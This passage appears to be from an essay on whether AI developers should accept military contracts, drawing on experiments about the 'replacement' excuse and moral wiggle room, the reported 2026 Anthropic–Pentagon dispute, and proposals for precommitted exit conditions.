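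Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, produced a much larger effect. Five buyers and five sellers traded units, and every trade cancelled a donation of measles vaccine that cost about €1.50. The share of people who attempted trades that earned them almost nothing was 16 per cent when each person could trade only one unit, 32 per cent when each could trade three, and 83 per cent when any one person could supply or buy everything in the market, which meant that holding back protected no vaccines. The result was the same in groups of people with similar, middling moral views, so a few ruthless traders did not cause it.

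Participants in all three markets thought trading was about equally inappropriate. They had stopped acting on their views of right and wrong, though those views had not changed. Afterwards they also believed their fellow traders were more callous than those traders' earlier private choices had shown.

In a more encouraging experiment by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir (2017), participants did not use the replacement excuse when a social norm clearly condemned the selfish act. They used it mainly when no such norm existed. This is hard to reconcile with the vaccine markets, where people thought the trades were wrong and made them anyway. The two designs differ in many ways, and it is not clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

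A company's board has weeks to decide, lawyers to consult and a reputation to lose, whereas a student in a laboratory decides anonymously in minutes. But a company also divides a decision among many people, each of whom can believe that the others would have approved it anyway. The experiments do not refute the replacement argument. In the market where 83 per cent attempted the harmful trades, other people probably would have made the trades that any one person refused. But the results give reason to check two beliefs that people accept too easily, that their own refusal would change nothing and that their rivals have fewer scruples.

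Both beliefs influenced events in February 2026. More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), they accused the Pentagon of dividing the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in, which could work only if none of them knew where the others stood. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon hours after the deadline, so anyone who had expected a rival to step in was right. But a company that signs because it expects its rivals to sign gives them the same reason to sign. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, developers could weaken the excuse by stating publicly, before any contract is on offer, which uses they consider wrong.

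### Emergencies without an end

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in early December 2025 Michael asked Amodei a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States that Anthropic's models could help to stop. Amodei's answer outraged Michael. This may be the same exchange as the disputed offer of real-time calls for exceptions to a red line.

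The question resembles the ticking-bomb story about torture, which the American legal philosopher David Luban attacked in his 2005 essay *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*. He objected that the story assumes there is a bomb, the prisoner knows where it is, and torture will make him talk in time, none of which real officials know. He discussed Abdul Hakim Murad, whom police in the Philippines tortured for weeks in 1995, learning of a plot against American airliners. The police had not known of the plot when they began, and would have gone on torturing him for nothing if there had been none.

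Luban also thought the story is misleading because it describes a single decision. Torture that works needs trained interrogators, doctors and lawyers, and an organisation that keeps them in practice. The real choice is whether to create that organisation, which will look for other cases after the first bomb.

The missile hypothetical assumes that the model can stop the attack and that only the developer's policy prevents it from doing so. A missile attack leaves perhaps minutes to respond, so the military would have to build the model into its defences and test it long before any launch. The developer would therefore face the real decision in peacetime, when it and the military could write a narrow exception for missile defence into the contract. This makes the hypothetical a poor argument for removing every restriction permanently.

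Luban's analogy has limits. Unlike shooting down a missile, torture wrongs someone even when it succeeds. Some emergencies are also real, and a developer that dismissed all claims of urgency would have had nothing to offer Ukraine in February 2022. His essay supports asking for evidence for each assumption in the story, but not rejecting such claims outright.

In her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, the German-born political theorist Hannah Arendt discussed Germans who kept their posts under the Nazis and later said they had stayed to prevent something worse. She replied that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". The regime's measures against the Jews came one after another, and people accepted each because refusing might make matters worse, until nothing worse was possible.

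No contract dispute in a democracy is comparable to this, but her remark about forgetting does not depend on the scale of the evil. A developer might supply a surveillance tool because a rival's version would do more harm. A few years later, its staff may think of the tool as an ordinary product and judge the next request only by what it would add to the company's existing work, without counting the harm the tool still does.

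Arendt's argument does not show that staying is always wrong. In 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, warned Danish politicians that the Nazis were about to deport Denmark's Jews, and more than 7,000 people escaped to Sweden. He could do this only because he had kept his post, and he used it against his government's plan at great risk to himself. A supplier that has agreed to express no view on operations has given up most of what made Duckwitz's position valuable.

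Rivalry with China creates a different problem, because it has no obvious end. Britain's supreme emergency, Walzer's term for a threat to a whole community's survival, ended once a Nazi victory became unlikely. Hegseth's memorandum, Google's explanation for dropping its weapons pledge and Amodei's essays all cite competition with rival powers, but none of them explains how to tell when the danger is over. The same argument can therefore be made for every military request.

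A small chance of preventing an enormous harm is also very hard to weigh. Suppose that defeat by an autocracy would do a million units of harm, and that a requested use would do 50. If the use lowers the chance of defeat by one in 10,000, it prevents 100 units of expected harm and the developer should permit it. If it lowers the chance by one in 100,000, it prevents only 10 and the developer should refuse. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart, so the answer depends on which one the person arguing chooses.

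The developer can at least add up the claims. Suppose officials put the total chance of defeat at 5 per cent, and over several years they justify 20 requests by saying each lowers it by half a percentage point. Together the requests would lower it by ten points, twice the original chance of defeat. Some of the claims must be exaggerated, even if no single one looks unreasonable.

Amodei could answer that a long-lasting danger is still real, and that democracies that waited for a crisis before arming would arm too late. This is a good reason to supply defensive tools steadily, but a weaker reason to suspend ordinary limits, because a danger that lasts for decades leaves time for legislation, testing and public debate.

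### Revenue and convenient ignorance

A developer that profits from agreeing will tend to find reasons to agree. The July 2025 contract was small for Anthropic, but insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that staying blacklisted would cost the company tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. Investors pressed for a settlement. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that Amodei had spoken with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that two venture-capital firms were seeking solutions through contacts in the Trump administration. One person briefed on the dispute called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

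Small errors can change the result. In the first example of the replacement formula, the answer changed when the chance of replacement passed two thirds, so an estimate of 70 per cent instead of 60 would reverse it. An executive who would like the contract could justify accepting it without lying, by slightly overestimating the chance that a competitor will take it.

People can also avoid learning what would make them refuse. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested this in 2007 with a game in which one participant divides money and the other has no say. In the first version, the divider could take $6 and leave the other $1, or give each of them $5. About three quarters chose the equal division.

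In the second version, the person deciding still got $6 or $5 but did not know which choice was better for the other player. There was an even chance that taking $6 would leave the other player with $5, in which case the selfish choice would do no harm. The person could click a button to see the true amounts for free. About 44 per cent did not click, and most of them took the $6. Many people who seem to care about fairness evidently care partly about not being plainly unfair, and they take advantage of any doubt they are allowed to keep. Dana, Weber and Kuang called this doubt "moral wiggle room".

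A developer that puts its model on a network it cannot see into has some of the same room to remain ignorant. Amodei could truthfully say in June that he did not know whether Claude had any part in the strike on the school in Minab. But a participant could remove the doubt with one click, whereas Anthropic would have needed access that the Pentagon had no obligation to give. It is fair to judge the developer by whether it asked for that access before it signed, and by what it did if the customer refused. Norms may not help much to prevent this evasion. Ziegler and colleagues mention a study by Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech in which reminders of social norms did not reduce people's demand for ignorance.

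Self-interest can also favour refusing a contract. According to The Decoder, Amodei could no longer give in without alienating employees and customers who had come to Anthropic because of his stand. So by March the company also had a commercial reason to refuse, and anyone who distrusts OpenAI's reasons for signing should be equally suspicious of Anthropic's reasons for holding out. Since self-interest can bias a developer towards either choice, leaning towards refusal is not enough to correct for it.

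Haste makes the bias harder to notice. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned a week after the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security, but wrote in a statement quoted by Ma (2026) that the lines on surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got".

### Deciding before the request arrives

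A developer can guard against all five failures by settling some questions before the customer is waiting for an answer. It can start by listing the requests it expects over the life of the contract and comparing them as a whole with the cost of leaving. In the example of the four concessions, this means comparing 20 with 8. The estimate will be rough, but it is better than an exact comparison that considers each request separately.

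The developer can also set exit conditions, deciding in advance what will make it stop supplying the customer. Suppose it announces that it will grant one concession and quit at the second request. If the customer believes this and wants to keep the contract, the harm stops at 5. If the customer asks anyway, the harm is 13, worse than quitting at the start but better than the 20 from four concessions. The announcement also makes the second request less likely, as long as the customer needs the developer more than it needs the concession.

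A developer could ask outside reviewers with security clearances and no stake in the contract to estimate the likely harms and the chance that a rival would take its place, without telling them what the deal is worth. It could also record its own forecasts and have the reviewers later compare them with what happened. An executive who had repeatedly been wrong that a rival was about to sign would then find it harder to make that claim again. But the government grants the clearances and can withdraw them, and reviewers who hope for more work may learn which answers please the company. A long fixed appointment, with a fee that does not depend on the verdict, would reduce the pressure to please the company, but the government could still withdraw the clearances.

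These remedies look a lot like rules. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. An exit condition is open to the same criticism. When the second request arrives, the developer may calculate that conceding would do less harm than leaving. Conceding would then show that the condition was worthless, but leaving would mean ignoring its own estimate of the outcome.

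A defender of outcome-weighing can answer that a developer under pressure has reason to distrust its own estimate that conceding would turn out better. Conceding will nearly always look better then, because the customer chose the size of the request, supplied the facts and set the deadline. Judged purely by results, a developer that expects this does better if it commits to a limit beforehand and does not reopen the question. While the request is pending, it behaves exactly like a developer that holds a side constraint, a limit it would keep regardless of results.

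The difference shows at scheduled reviews, when no deadline is pending and a developer that weighs outcomes can change the condition if the facts have changed. If autonomous weapons became reliable, for instance, it ought to relax a condition based on their unreliability, which the Catholic theologians would not do. Exit conditions can also govern the customer's conduct instead of which uses are allowed. A developer might permit target ranking but stop supplying it if the army's error rate exceeds 2 per cent. This allows more than a ban would and less than "any lawful use".

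A condition of this kind has some of the weaknesses of a red line. The army can change what it counts as an error, and a developer that cannot see the classified records has to accept the army's figure. Better conditions are ones the developer can observe for itself, such as a cancelled inspection, a cleared engineer shut out of a meeting, or a quarterly report that does not arrive.
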